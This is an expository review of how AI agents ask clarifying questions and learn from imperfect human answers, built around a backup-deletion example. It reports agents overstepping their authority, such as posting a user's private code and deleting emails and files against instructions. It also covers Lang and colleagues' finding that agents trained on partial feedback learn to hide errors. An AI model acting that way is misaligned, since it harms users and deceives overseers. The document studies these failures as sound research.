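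### Ask2Decide: do models ask about the facts that matter?

Removing the whole task is a crude test, because any question about the task is a good one. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, November 2026) uses a harder test called Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans, rostering nurses and assigning aircraft to gates. The agent gets a short request and records that are incomplete or out of date. An "operator", played by a person or a language model, knows the facts that the records lack.

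In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles. Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 today, rather than 11:40 as the records state, and this changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which doesn't affect the best plan. Tang and colleagues call the second fact a "twin" because it has the same form as a fact that matters and sounds just as important. The tasks contain 235 hidden facts, including 95 twins.

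A solver, a program that finds the best plan exactly, determines which facts matter. A plan that nobody could carry out has a loss of 1. The loss of any other plan is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to a limit of 1. The regret of not knowing fact h is then

Δ(h) = min over plans x of max{ loss of x without h, loss of x with h }.

Regret here is the loss that even the safest plan might incur. If one plan is best either way, regret is zero and there is no reason to ask. Like value of information, regret measures how much a fact matters to a decision, but it uses the worst case, so it doesn't require probabilities.

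A fact can affect the result without affecting the decision. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The best recipe stays the same, so the agent loses nothing by not knowing that price. The true price of maltose is worth asking about because it changes the best recipe.

The value of a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. In the ride task, not knowing about a 25-minute limit on each ride causes no regret if the agent knows only the records, but a regret of 0.141 once it knows the other hidden facts. Tang and colleagues count a fact as relevant if it matters in either situation.

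The agent knows that its first plan will count, so it should ask before planning. The operator can send up to 15 messages and answers only specific questions, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?", not general ones like "Any other constraints?" If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it twice.

These are the results for four models, with a simulated operator that Tang and colleagues had adjusted to answer more like a person:

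| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Relevant facts learned before first plan | Twins learned before first plan | Last plan infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 58% |

When the same models received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans couldn't be carried out, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning.

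GLM-5.3 Flash clearly asked too little. The other three models asked regularly, but they learned the relevant facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than they learned the twins. This difference disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

Models showed little sign of asking too much when nothing was missing. On the 24 smaller tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked more than four questions per task when the facts were hidden and fewer than one per ten tasks when the operator's first message contained them all.

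Three features of the test affect what these numbers mean. First, the ban on open questions removes one of the easiest ways to find an exception such as a legal hold. Second, the test has no score for an ideal questioner. An agent can work out that its plan depends on vehicle 1's return time, but it can't know whether that time has changed until it asks, so even an ideal questioner would ask about some twins. Third, only 9% of the hidden facts change the objective. Most are about the state of the world, such as a closed road, so the results are better evidence of how well agents find missing facts than of how well they choose between readings of a goal.

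### How people replied to a wrong plan

Tang and colleagues had 19 volunteers play the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the tasks, to see how people answer an agent's questions. The agent was always DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The volunteers weren't experts, so they received notes with the hidden facts, and software checked each plan for them.

After a wrong plan, 43% of the volunteers' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. Often the volunteers said only that the plan was wrong. When an ordinary language model played the operator, 7% of its replies left out the correcting fact.

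Simulated users can therefore make an agent's job easier than real people do, because a rejection that includes the missing fact lets the agent fix its plan without asking anything. But this made little difference to the last plans, of which 7.6% were infeasible with people and 6.1% with the ordinary simulator. The first plans were infeasible more often with the simulator (48.5%) than with people (32.9%). The adjusted simulator left out the correcting fact 48% of the time, much closer to the human rate.

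Rejecting a model's plans also hides how poorly it asks questions. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans. Tang and colleagues therefore judge how well a model asks by its first plan. That measure also suits the backup example, because the administrator can't reject a deletion after it has happened.

### ClarEval: how well coding agents ask when told to

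In *ClarEval*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) tested how efficiently coding agents ask clarifying questions. They made three ambiguous versions of each of 750 programming problems, 2,250 in total. One version removed the goal, one removed a technical requirement, and one replaced a precise term with a vague one. A script answered the agents' questions.

All eleven agents had instructions to ask, so ClarEval measures the quality of their questions rather than their willingness to ask. Two of its measures are the share of missing requirements that an agent recovers and how many exchanges into the conversation, on average, it recovers them. The second measure leaves out requirements that the agent never recovers, so it needs to be read with the first. CodeLlama-70B averaged 1.60 exchanges and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 1.90, but CodeLlama-70B recovered only 38.5% of the requirements, while Claude Opus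 4.1 recovered 93.0%.

A combined score, efficiency-adjusted recall, gives less credit for later answers:

EAR = (1/|P|) Σ 1/log₂(t + 1),

where P is the set of missing requirements, and t is the exchange in which the agent recovered each one. Requirements it never recovered add nothing. An agent that recovers one of two requirements in the first exchange and the other in the third scores (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75.

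| Model (all released by 2025) | Requirements recovered | Average exchange | EAR (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT5-Coder | 95.1% | 1.49 | 0.722 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 93.0% | 1.90 | 0.605 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3% | 1.72 | 0.570 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.3% | 2.40 | 0.365 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 38.5% | 1.60 | 0.279 |

GPT5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message, while Qwen2.5-Coder might ask what type of data to expect, wait for the answer, and then ask about the sorting order. ClarEval's score counts exchanges rather than questions, so it doesn't penalise an agent for adding five pointless questions to a useful one. ClarEval also contains no clear problems, so it can't test whether agents ask questions when nothing needs clarifying.

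Li and colleagues also measured the harm from guessing. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote correct code for 8.94% of the ambiguous problems without asking anything, and for 89.02% once it had the missing information. The gap is wide partly because they removed details that the solution needed. The success rate was lowest for vague terms, at 6.71%. An agent may notice a missing requirement but mistake a word like "old" or "fast" for a complete instruction.

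### Agents that exceed their authority

A model can also do something the user never authorised. Zhang, Li and colleagues (October 2026) measured this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, using 286 tasks built from 44 real cases of agents overstepping. In one, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's private code there.

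They ran four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three software frameworks. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from cases in which agents were already known to have overstepped. They therefore go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep on one of them. Their results are better evidence of how agents handle tempting situations than of how often such situations arise.

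The agents could contact a simulated user, who would refuse any unauthorised action they proposed. They contacted the user before finishing the task in 31.8% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in 8.3% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 45.6%. Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked and in 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, framework, reasoning effort and kind of task. Asking may not be the cause, since whatever makes an agent ask in a particular run may also make it more careful. The 14.0% figure also suggests that agents often asked about something other than the action that exceeded their authority.

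In some of these failures, the agent didn't need to ask a question because the user had already answered it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, told an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she said so. The agent started deleting them anyway, apparently because her instruction had dropped out of its working memory.

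SmarterArticles also reports a test much like the backup example. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, was given a harmless clean-up job and deleted every file it could see, including the only copy of a login credentials file.

### How often a deployed agent asks

Benchmarks use artificial tasks, but developers can also observe their agents in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed a sample of 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

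Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request 13% of the time, and to get approval for an action 11% of the time. In 32% of interruptions by users, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. Claude Code may have needed to ask for some of that information itself.

The pattern is encouraging because harder tasks usually leave more to clarify. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The records don't show how often Claude Code should have asked but didn't, and a Claude model sorted the reasons into categories. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so the figures don't show what a model would do without that training.

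### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which contains Anthropic's written rules for Claude, tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request, reading it "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. Claude should ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but the document also warns against excessive caution, because failing to help usually has a downside.

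The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". It should take extra care with actions hard to reverse, such as deleting a file.

Neither document specifies how much doubt justifies a question. For the old backups, an assistant following the "most plausible interpretation" would act on H1, but H1 has only a 50% chance of being right, which is a reason to ask under "genuine ambiguity". Under OpenAI's more specific advice, the assistant should ask about backup A because whether to delete it depends on which reading is correct, but it would still miss a legal hold on backup D.

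Other instructions can also override a rule about asking. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in an earlier version of the spec, where the rule on clarifying questions is only a "guideline". OpenAI lets context override guidelines even when nobody says so explicitly. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

### Weighing an interruption against a wrong guess

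Whether a question is worth asking depends heavily on how bad a wrong guess would be. Suppose asking takes half a minute of the user's time. If the user could undo a wrong guess in one minute, the assistant should ask only when the answer has more than a 50% chance of preventing one. If a wrong guess would destroy a day's work (480 minutes), a chance of about 0.1% is enough.

An assistant can save people a lot of time by asking for approval only before irreversible actions. Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API appeared irreversible. At half a minute each, approving 1,000 actions would take more than eight hours, while approving only the eight irreversible ones would take four minutes. The 0.8% is a rough estimate, because a Claude model judged each action without seeing the rest of the job. The share would also be higher for an agent that cleans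 up storage, which deletes things far more often than most agents do.

People tire of approving everything. Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can turn this off. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble. Watching works only if they can step in before the damage, which is difficult when an agent deletes thousands of files in a minute or two.

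Asking more often won't help much if the questions are poorly chosen, as GPT-6.1 Sol's results on the larger Ask2Decide tasks show. But good questions can do more than prevent mistakes. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) compared Claude Code with Aporia, a coding assistant that asks its users about design choices. People using Aporia made about three times as many design decisions, but this doesn't prove their programs were better. Four participants found some questions irrelevant, and one of them called some "too detailed" and others "too obvious". Another participant said the questions reduced the effort of planning.

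## When the person's answer is wrong

A well-chosen question doesn't help if the reply is wrong. The administrator may know which backups should be deleted and still answer wrongly about one of them. They may not recognize the file name, they may forget that a machine is still in use, or the screen may leave out a detail that would have changed their answer. Asking again corrects only some kinds of mistake.

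### Questions that make no sense to the person

In 1992, Eric Baum and Kevin Lang tried to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits. Their algorithm made up pictures and asked people to label them. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that a typical picture was something like a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. People's answers were so inconsistent that the attempt failed. According to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), many of the pictures contained no recognisable symbol.

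The people knew what a 5 looks like, but they couldn't use that knowledge on these pictures. An algorithm that searches for the boundary between two classes tends to produce such pictures. Each pixel in the image halfway between a 5 and a 7 is the average of the corresponding pixels in the two originals, so the image looks like a smear rather than an ambiguous digit that someone might write in a hurry.

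The usual remedy is to ask only about real cases, either from a collection or as they come up. Settles points out that these questions will at least be sensible. But the collection may lack the cases that would show which interpretation is right, such as CoinRun levels with the coin moved.

*Textual Membership Queries* (Zarecki and Markovitch, 2018) proposes a compromise for text, in which a program modifies a small set of labelled examples to make new ones. A modified sentence is more likely to make sense than one invented from nothing.

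Invented cases work well when no person has to recognise them. Settles describes a robot that designed experiments on yeast and ran them to see whether the yeast grew. Its materials cost about a third as much as if it had always run the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as if it had chosen experiments at random.

A program can also let people answer "I don't know", which is easier to learn from than a wrong answer. Angluin and colleagues compared a respondent who says this about certain cases with one who answers them wrongly. They proved that if a program can learn a family of rules efficiently despite the wrong answers, some program can also learn it efficiently despite the "I don't know" answers. They left open whether the reverse is true, but found one family for which wrong answers require vastly more questions.

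In one version of their theory, the program may classify the unanswered cases however it likes, because it hardly matters whether a blur counts as a 5 or a 7. That reasoning doesn't apply to backups. An administrator who doesn't recognise a file called "srv7_tmp2" can't say whether to delete it, but the file may hold the payroll records. If the administrator answers "I don't know", the assistant should keep the file and find out what is in it.

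### The most informative cases are often the hardest

Real cases can be hard to judge too, and a program that looks for informative cases will pick hard ones more often than random selection would. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, call most active learning strategies "noise seeking" on many natural problems. To find the line between two classes, a program asks about cases close to it, and those are often the ones people label inconsistently.

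The harm from a wrong answer depends on which question it answers. Suppose the administrator wants to delete everything older than 90 days, and the assistant looks for the limit by repeatedly halving a range of 0 to 1,000 days. With correct answers, it asks about copies that are 500, 250, 125, 62 and then 94 days old. If the administrator mistakenly clicks "keep" for the 94-day copy, the assistant will set the limit at about 94 days, which is nearly right. If they make the same mistake for the 500-day copy, it will set the limit at about 500 days, because a search by halving never returns to a range it has ruled out.

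Balcan and colleagues' algorithm, A², needs more than one conflicting answer to drop a rule. It asks about a random sample of the disputed cases and calculates a lower and an upper limit for each rule's error rate. It drops a rule only when that rule's lower limit is above another rule's upper limit. For example, if the limits are 10% and 20% for one rule and 15% and 30% for another, A² keeps both, but it drops a third rule whose lower limit is 25%. For threshold rules, A² still needs exponentially fewer answers than sampling at random from all cases, provided that wrong answers are rare enough for the accuracy required.

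However, A² measures errors against the person's own answers. If the administrator is wrong about the same kind of backup every time, the rule that reproduces the mistake will have the lowest error rate.

*Investigating the Effects of Selective Sampling on the Annotation Task* (Hachey, Alex and Becker, 2005) tested whether people find the selected cases harder. Two astrophysics PhD students marked the names of instruments, celestial objects and similar terms in the same 1,000 sentences from research abstracts. The researchers ranked the sentences by how much two classifiers disagreed about them. The students agreed less often on the top-ranked sentences and took longer over each word. The effect on agreement was small, with correlations between −0.09 and −0.15 for whole sentences, and nearly all the students' disagreements were about where a phrase began or ended.

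Choosing sentences still helped, because the program reached the same accuracy with about 24,000 words of chosen text as with 39,000 words of random text. The chosen text would have to take more than 60% longer per word to cancel that saving.

Most experiments can't detect this effect because no person answers the questions. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) explains that researchers usually take the labels from an existing dataset, as if every case were equally easy to label. Even studies of unreliable respondents have often simulated them with machine learning models, according to *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations* (2026). A common simulation gives every case the same chance of a wrong label, but *The Interaction Between Supervised Learning and Crowdsourcing* found that people agreed strongly on many examples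 and disagreed completely on others.

A method for choosing questions can work with simulated answers and fail with real ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests a new method for choosing comparisons. The method did as well as or better than other algorithms on most of 12 tasks with simulated answers. When the comparisons came from real people, none of the tested methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones, and none learned the preferences well. The new method assumes that all the answers come from one person, but the real answers came from many, so differences in taste may explain part of the failure.

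A program can also waste questions on cases it can't learn from, even if every answer is right. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) used four datasets to train five models to answer questions about pictures. Established methods for choosing which examples to label generally did no better than choosing at random.

In these datasets, the models never learned to answer about 25% to 30% of the examples. Some required reading a word in the picture, and others required outside knowledge, such as what the symbol on a car's hood means. The models stayed uncertain about these examples, so the program kept choosing more of them. When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly examples of this kind, the examples it chose became up to two or three times as efficient as random ones.

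A method based on information gain failed as well. Information gain should avoid this problem, because it subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the goal were known. But the method estimates both kinds of uncertainty from the model itself, and when the model can't read, those estimates don't reliably show that more labels won't help.

Karamcheti and colleagues could identify the unlearnable examples only because they already had all the labels. They suggest that future systems could learn to recognise and skip such cases, but that would be risky for the backups. If the assistant can't see the list of legal holds, it will get different answers about backups that look identical to it. It should ask for the list, or ask about every backup of that kind, instead of treating the conflicting answers as noise.

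### Telling people what to look at

People also leave out things that matter, as the volunteers in Ask2Decide often did. One reason is that people can't attend to everything at once. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for robots that learn from people with this limitation.

In an example from Merker and colleagues, a person shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee. The person steers carefully around a laptop but pays little attention to how close the mug comes to someone nearby, so the robot may conclude that this distance doesn't matter. An earlier method would ask for more demonstrations, but the person has already struggled to demonstrate this part of the task. Merker and colleagues instead have the robot ask which of two movements the person prefers.

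The robot first looks for gaps in the teaching. It uses the variation in each feature across the demonstrations to estimate which features the person neglected, and a language model judges which ones are irrelevant to the task. The robot then adjusts its beliefs about how much the person cares about each feature:

| Feature | Example | Belief before the first question |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | distance from the laptop | what the demonstrations suggest |
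| Neglected | distance from the person nearby | no opinion |
| Irrelevant | distance from an apple on the table | close to zero |

These beliefs, which the researchers call an informed prior, form a bell curve over the list of weights w:

P(w) ∝ exp(−½ (w − μ)ᵀ Λ (w − μ)).

Here μ holds the robot's best guess for each weight, and Λ describes how sure it is. For a neglected feature, both are zero. For an irrelevant feature, the guess is zero, and the robot's certainty increases with the probability that the feature is irrelevant. The robot then chooses comparisons by information gain. Since it is mainly uncertain about the neglected features, it picks pairs of movements that differ in those features. Without the adjustment, it would use its early questions to correct false beliefs from the demonstrations.

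The robot can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on that. It then assumes that the person did so when it interprets the answer. In the Bradley-Terry model from earlier, a single number β describes how reliably the person chooses. Merker and colleagues give each feature l its own β:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σₗ βₗ wₗ [φₗ(A) − φₗ(B)])).

If βₗ is zero, feature l has no effect on the choice. The robot sets βₗ to zero for every feature it didn't ask the person to consider.

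Suppose movement A keeps the mug farther from a nearby person than movement B does, but takes it closer to the laptop. Someone who cares about both, but more about the laptop, will choose B. If the robot asks them to focus on the nearby person, they will choose A. This shows that they care about the mug's distance from that person, but not how much they care about it compared with its distance from the laptop.

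Merker and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, each with four features that mattered and four that didn't. They scored the robot's preferred movements using the true reward function. The informed prior beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, across 20 combinations of neglected features. The paper's headline gain of up to 30.8% is the largest for any combination, and it occurred after four questions in a task with two neglected features.

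Explanations had mixed effects in the simulations. With one neglected feature, robots that used both the informed prior and explanations did best after a few questions and then got worse, because the answers carried no information about how to balance that feature against the others.

Twelve people then taught a simulated robot to carry coffee. The researchers told them the goals, which were to keep the mug upright and close to the table, and away from the laptop and the person nearby. Each participant tried all four combinations of a standard or informed prior, with or without explanations. In each one they answered ten comparisons for a robot with poor information about the laptop and ten for a robot with poor information about the person nearby. In these results, a larger F means a clearer effect relative to the variation between participants:

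| Effect | F(1, 11) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Informed prior on the learned reward | 126.68 | < 0.001 |
| Explanations on the learned reward | 71.92 | < 0.001 |
| Extra benefit of using both | 15.33 | 0.002 |
| Explanations on how easy the questions felt | 15.31 | 0.002 |
| Explanations on understanding the questions' purpose | 6.66 | 0.026 |
| Explanations on feeling able to tell the robot what it needed to learn | 2.96 | 0.113 |
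| Explanations on perceived workload (lower) | 16.37 | 0.002 |

Both parts of the method therefore helped the robot learn, but participants didn't significantly prefer any of the four versions. One found it helpful to get a cue about what to attend to, while another wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest.

The study's conditions were easier than those in real use in two ways. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, which it would normally have to estimate. They also gave the participants their goals in instructions, which participants could check if they lost track of what mattered. In any setting, the robot can draw attention only to features it already represents, so a backup assistant with no concept of a legal hold couldn't remind the administrator about one.

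### Judging work that the person can't fully see

Directing people's attention doesn't help if the screen doesn't show what they need. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what an agent learns from people who see only part of what it did.

In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA. The person sees only a log, and the agent can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have skipped the installation, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the error.

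Suppose that a skipped installation is worth 0 to the person, a visible failure −5 and a hidden failure −6 (invented numbers). If the person thinks there is a 20% chance that a log without errors hides a failure, that log is worth 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2, so they will prefer it to a log that shows an error, which is worth −5. An agent that learns from these choices will learn to hide its errors, even though the person considers a hidden failure worse than a visible one.

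In general, let G(s) be the true value of a sequence of events s, and B(s′ | o) the probability that the person gives to s′ after observing o. To the person, what happened appears to be worth

G_obs = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′), summed over every sequence s′ that the person considers possible.

Standard training on their feedback maximises this apparent value. Lang and colleagues proved that if the training favours worse behaviour over the best behaviour, the resulting agent has at least one of two faults. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better than it would if it behaved best, and people overestimate it more. In overjustification, it gives up real value so that people won't underestimate it. For example, an agent may fill the log with unwanted details because a sceptical person would take a short log to mean that it had installed nothing.

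One remedy is to interpret the answers in light of what the person believed. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated person in four settings. A learner that knew the person's beliefs found the best behaviour in three of them, while a standard learner found it in none. The researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the answers in that setting didn't contain enough information to determine the goal.

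Even if we know exactly what the person believes, we may not be able to determine the goal from their answers. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the person thinks both cases are equally likely, their answers depend only on the average value of the two. They would give the same answers if they valued both at 4 as if they valued normal logging at 0 and suppressed errors at 8, but with the second set of values, the agent should suppress errors. We can't distinguish these goals by asking more questions about such logs.

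A person also can't realistically be expected to have a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling only which features the person thinks are present. They cite an earlier experiment in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. A standard learner would take their approval as a reason to put the hand there again, but a learner that knew what they believed could attribute the approval to grasping. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to estimate such beliefs, but their work is theoretical and they haven't tested this.

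Showing the person more is often simpler. Before asking about a backup, the assistant could display its contents and say whether another copy exists. For work that takes too long to check in full, Lang and colleagues mention combining many quick judgments based on partial evidence with a few thorough ones based on complete evidence. They also suggest letting people question the agent about what happened, but nobody has a reliable way to ensure its answers reflect the information it has.

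### When it helps to ask again

Suppose the administrator answers wrongly one time in ten. If every mistake is a separate accident, such as a misclick, the assistant can repeat the question and go with the majority. With three answers, the majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, which has a probability of

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Now suppose that half of the mistakes have a lasting cause. For 5% of the backups, the name is misleading, and anyone who reads it gives the wrong answer. The other mistakes are still accidents, and a single answer is still wrong one time in ten. These are the chances that the majority is wrong:

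| Number of answers | All mistakes are accidents | Half come from misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 101 | almost 0 | 5.0% |

More answers can't bring the last column below 5%, whether they come from one administrator or 101. They can also make the assistant far too confident. If it starts out considering "delete" and "keep" equally likely and treats all mistakes as accidents, five answers of "delete" give odds of about 59,000 to 1 that deletion is right. Allowing for misleading names, the real odds are about 14 to 1. A four-to-one vote for deletion would be much better evidence than a unanimous one, because a misleading name would have fooled all five people.

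People do make the same mistakes as each other, as some of the programmers did in the TiCoder study.

Angluin and colleagues call errors persistent if repeating the question always gets the same answer. A program then has to compare answers to related questions instead. If the administrator may have misread the name of backup F, the assistant could ask whether to keep old copies from machines that are still in use, since the answer doesn't depend on that name. This won't work if the same misunderstanding affects both questions, for example if the administrator is wrong about which machines are in use.

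Extra respondents help most when they have different information. One person could judge a backup by its name and another by its contents. A program can also give more weight to reliable people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that give each person their own β. But if the program judges reliability by how often each person agrees with the others, the one administrator who knows about the legal hold will look unreliable. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) criticises many methods for assuming that each case has a single right label and treating all disagreement as error.

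### How well the remedies have held up

Comparisons can help people who know what they want but have trouble expressing it. An administrator may find it easier to say which of two backups matters more than to name an age limit. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) cites several methods that learn from comparisons, including some that tolerate wrong answers. In Merker and colleagues' work, people rated comparisons as much less physically demanding than guiding a robot's arm by hand, although the difference in overall workload wasn't significant.

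Comparisons alone don't show what to delete, since someone who would rather delete X than Y may want to keep both. They also don't supply information the person lacks. In the CUDA example, the person chose the wrong log in a direct comparison.

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it can't correct | Main evidence here |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" option | guesses about cases the person can't identify | mistakes the person is confident about | proofs by Angluin and colleagues |
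| Comparisons | difficulty in expressing a preference | missing information | robot studies with people |
| More answers or more people | separate accidents | mistakes with a shared cause | probability theory |
| Directing attention | neglect of a feature the program knows about | neglect of a feature it doesn't know about | Merker and colleagues' study of 12 people |
| Modelling the person's beliefs | some mistakes from a partial view | goals that lead to identical answers | Lang and colleagues' simulated person |
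| Showing more evidence | mistakes from a partial view | evidence the person can't understand | proposals only |

None of these studies tested a remedy on people's answers about unfamiliar kinds of cases. Merker and colleagues scored the learned rewards on new movements, but in the same tabletop scene the participants had judged. Lang and colleagues' simulated person judged the same kind of installation the agent then had to carry out.

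Baum's algorithm came closest to testing people on unfamiliar cases. It showed them blurs unlike any they had seen before, and their answers were unreliable. An assistant that estimates the administrator's error rate from ordinary backups may therefore rely too much on the administrator's answers about strange ones.

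## When the person has no settled answer

Some questions are about things the person has never decided. They can still reply, but the reply may not reflect a view they held before the question. Most remedies for a wrong answer, such as a clearer screen, more facts or more attention, assume that the person already has a right answer to give.

In this section, a question is settled if every fair way of informing the person and letting them think would lead to the same answer, and unsettled if equally fair ways would lead to different answers.

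| Situation | Example | With all the facts and time to think, the administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken answer | clicks "keep" by accident | gives the answer they had in mind all along |
| Preference not yet formed | has never heard of the kind of backup in question | reaches the same answer from any fair explanation |
| Unsettled question | has never weighed the two things at stake | reaches an answer that depends on how the assistant explains or asks |

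The boundary of "fair" is vague. A lie is unfair, but people disagree about which true facts an explanation should put first. The practical test is to ask the question in more than one way and see whether the answers match.

### A backup that is also evidence

Suppose the disk holds another backup, G, which is 100 days old and comes from a retired machine that has a newer backup. G should be deleted under H1, H2 and H3. It contains customer records that the company promised to delete after 90 days. It also contains the only copy of some emails that show how a manager treated a former employee, who hasn't sued.

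A lawyer can answer part of this, since the law may require a company to keep evidence when it expects a lawsuit. Suppose the lawyer says the company may do either. The administrator then has all the facts, but still has to weigh a promise to customers against fairness to the former employee. The instruction to delete old backups doesn't help, because the administrator only wanted to free space.

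The backup on legal hold was different. There the company had already decided to keep it, and the assistant simply lacked the right hypothesis.

The assistant could ask, "Shall I delete the customer records that we promised to delete ten days ago?" The administrator might well say yes. But the same administrator might say no if the assistant asked, "Shall I destroy the only evidence of how this employee was treated?" Both questions accurately describe the same records. If the assistant starts at even odds and assumes that one answer in ten is wrong, it will be 90% sure that it should delete the records after a yes to the first question, or 90% sure that it should keep them after a no to the second.

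### A goal whose terms go out of date

A goal can also become unsettled because its words stop fitting the world. de Blanc (2011) studied this in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is its model of its environment, including what sorts of things exist. If the agent replaces its ontology, its old goal may refer to things that the new ontology doesn't contain. In one example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms, but then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

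De Blanc proposed a way to translate goals, and tried it on a small case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones, and another map back, so that each model can predict as accurately as possible what the other predicts. The value of a new state s is then

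U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) U_old(s′),

where φ(s′ | s) is the probability that s corresponds to the old state s′. In the best of ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor matched the two ends of the old one. The right-hand end was therefore worth 1 and every other cell 0, as most people would expect.

Suppose the goal had been to stay in the left half of the corridor, so that the two left-hand cells were worth 1 each. De Blanc's map matches the new middle cell to the second old cell with probability 0.503 and to the third with probability 0.496, so the middle cell would be worth about a half. That number comes from the search for a good map, and nobody has decided whether the middle counts as left. A programmer asked by the agent would have to decide on the spot.

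Many changes of theory cause no such trouble. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) says the usual examples have moderately obvious resolutions. Temperature is one such example, since physicists still define it in quantum theory. LessWrong's *ontological crisis* gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a human example. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, doubts this is a severe case, because a world of people and matter isn't very different from the same world with gods in it. Dai expects more difficulty if people can one day run many copies of themselves or merge into group minds. For example, someone who believes in "one person, one vote" hasn't decided how many votes the copies should get.

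### Model splintering

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has a broader term, model splintering, for what happens when a concept works in one model of the world and comes apart in a more detailed one. Let R be a reward function in the old model, and let q turn a situation in the new model into one in the old model by dropping the extra detail. A new reward function R* carries the old one over if

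R*(x) = R(q(x))

for every familiar situation x. Usually many functions do this. The reward splinters when several natural ones disagree about situations outside the familiar range.

In the backup example, the old model might record only a backup's age and machine, while the new one also records whether it is evidence. "Delete what is past its date" and "delete what nobody will need" give the same result for every ordinary old backup, so both extend the old rule to the new model, but they give different results for G. Extra detail doesn't always create such a conflict. If the new model also recorded the colour of the disk's casing, no natural version of the rule would depend on it.

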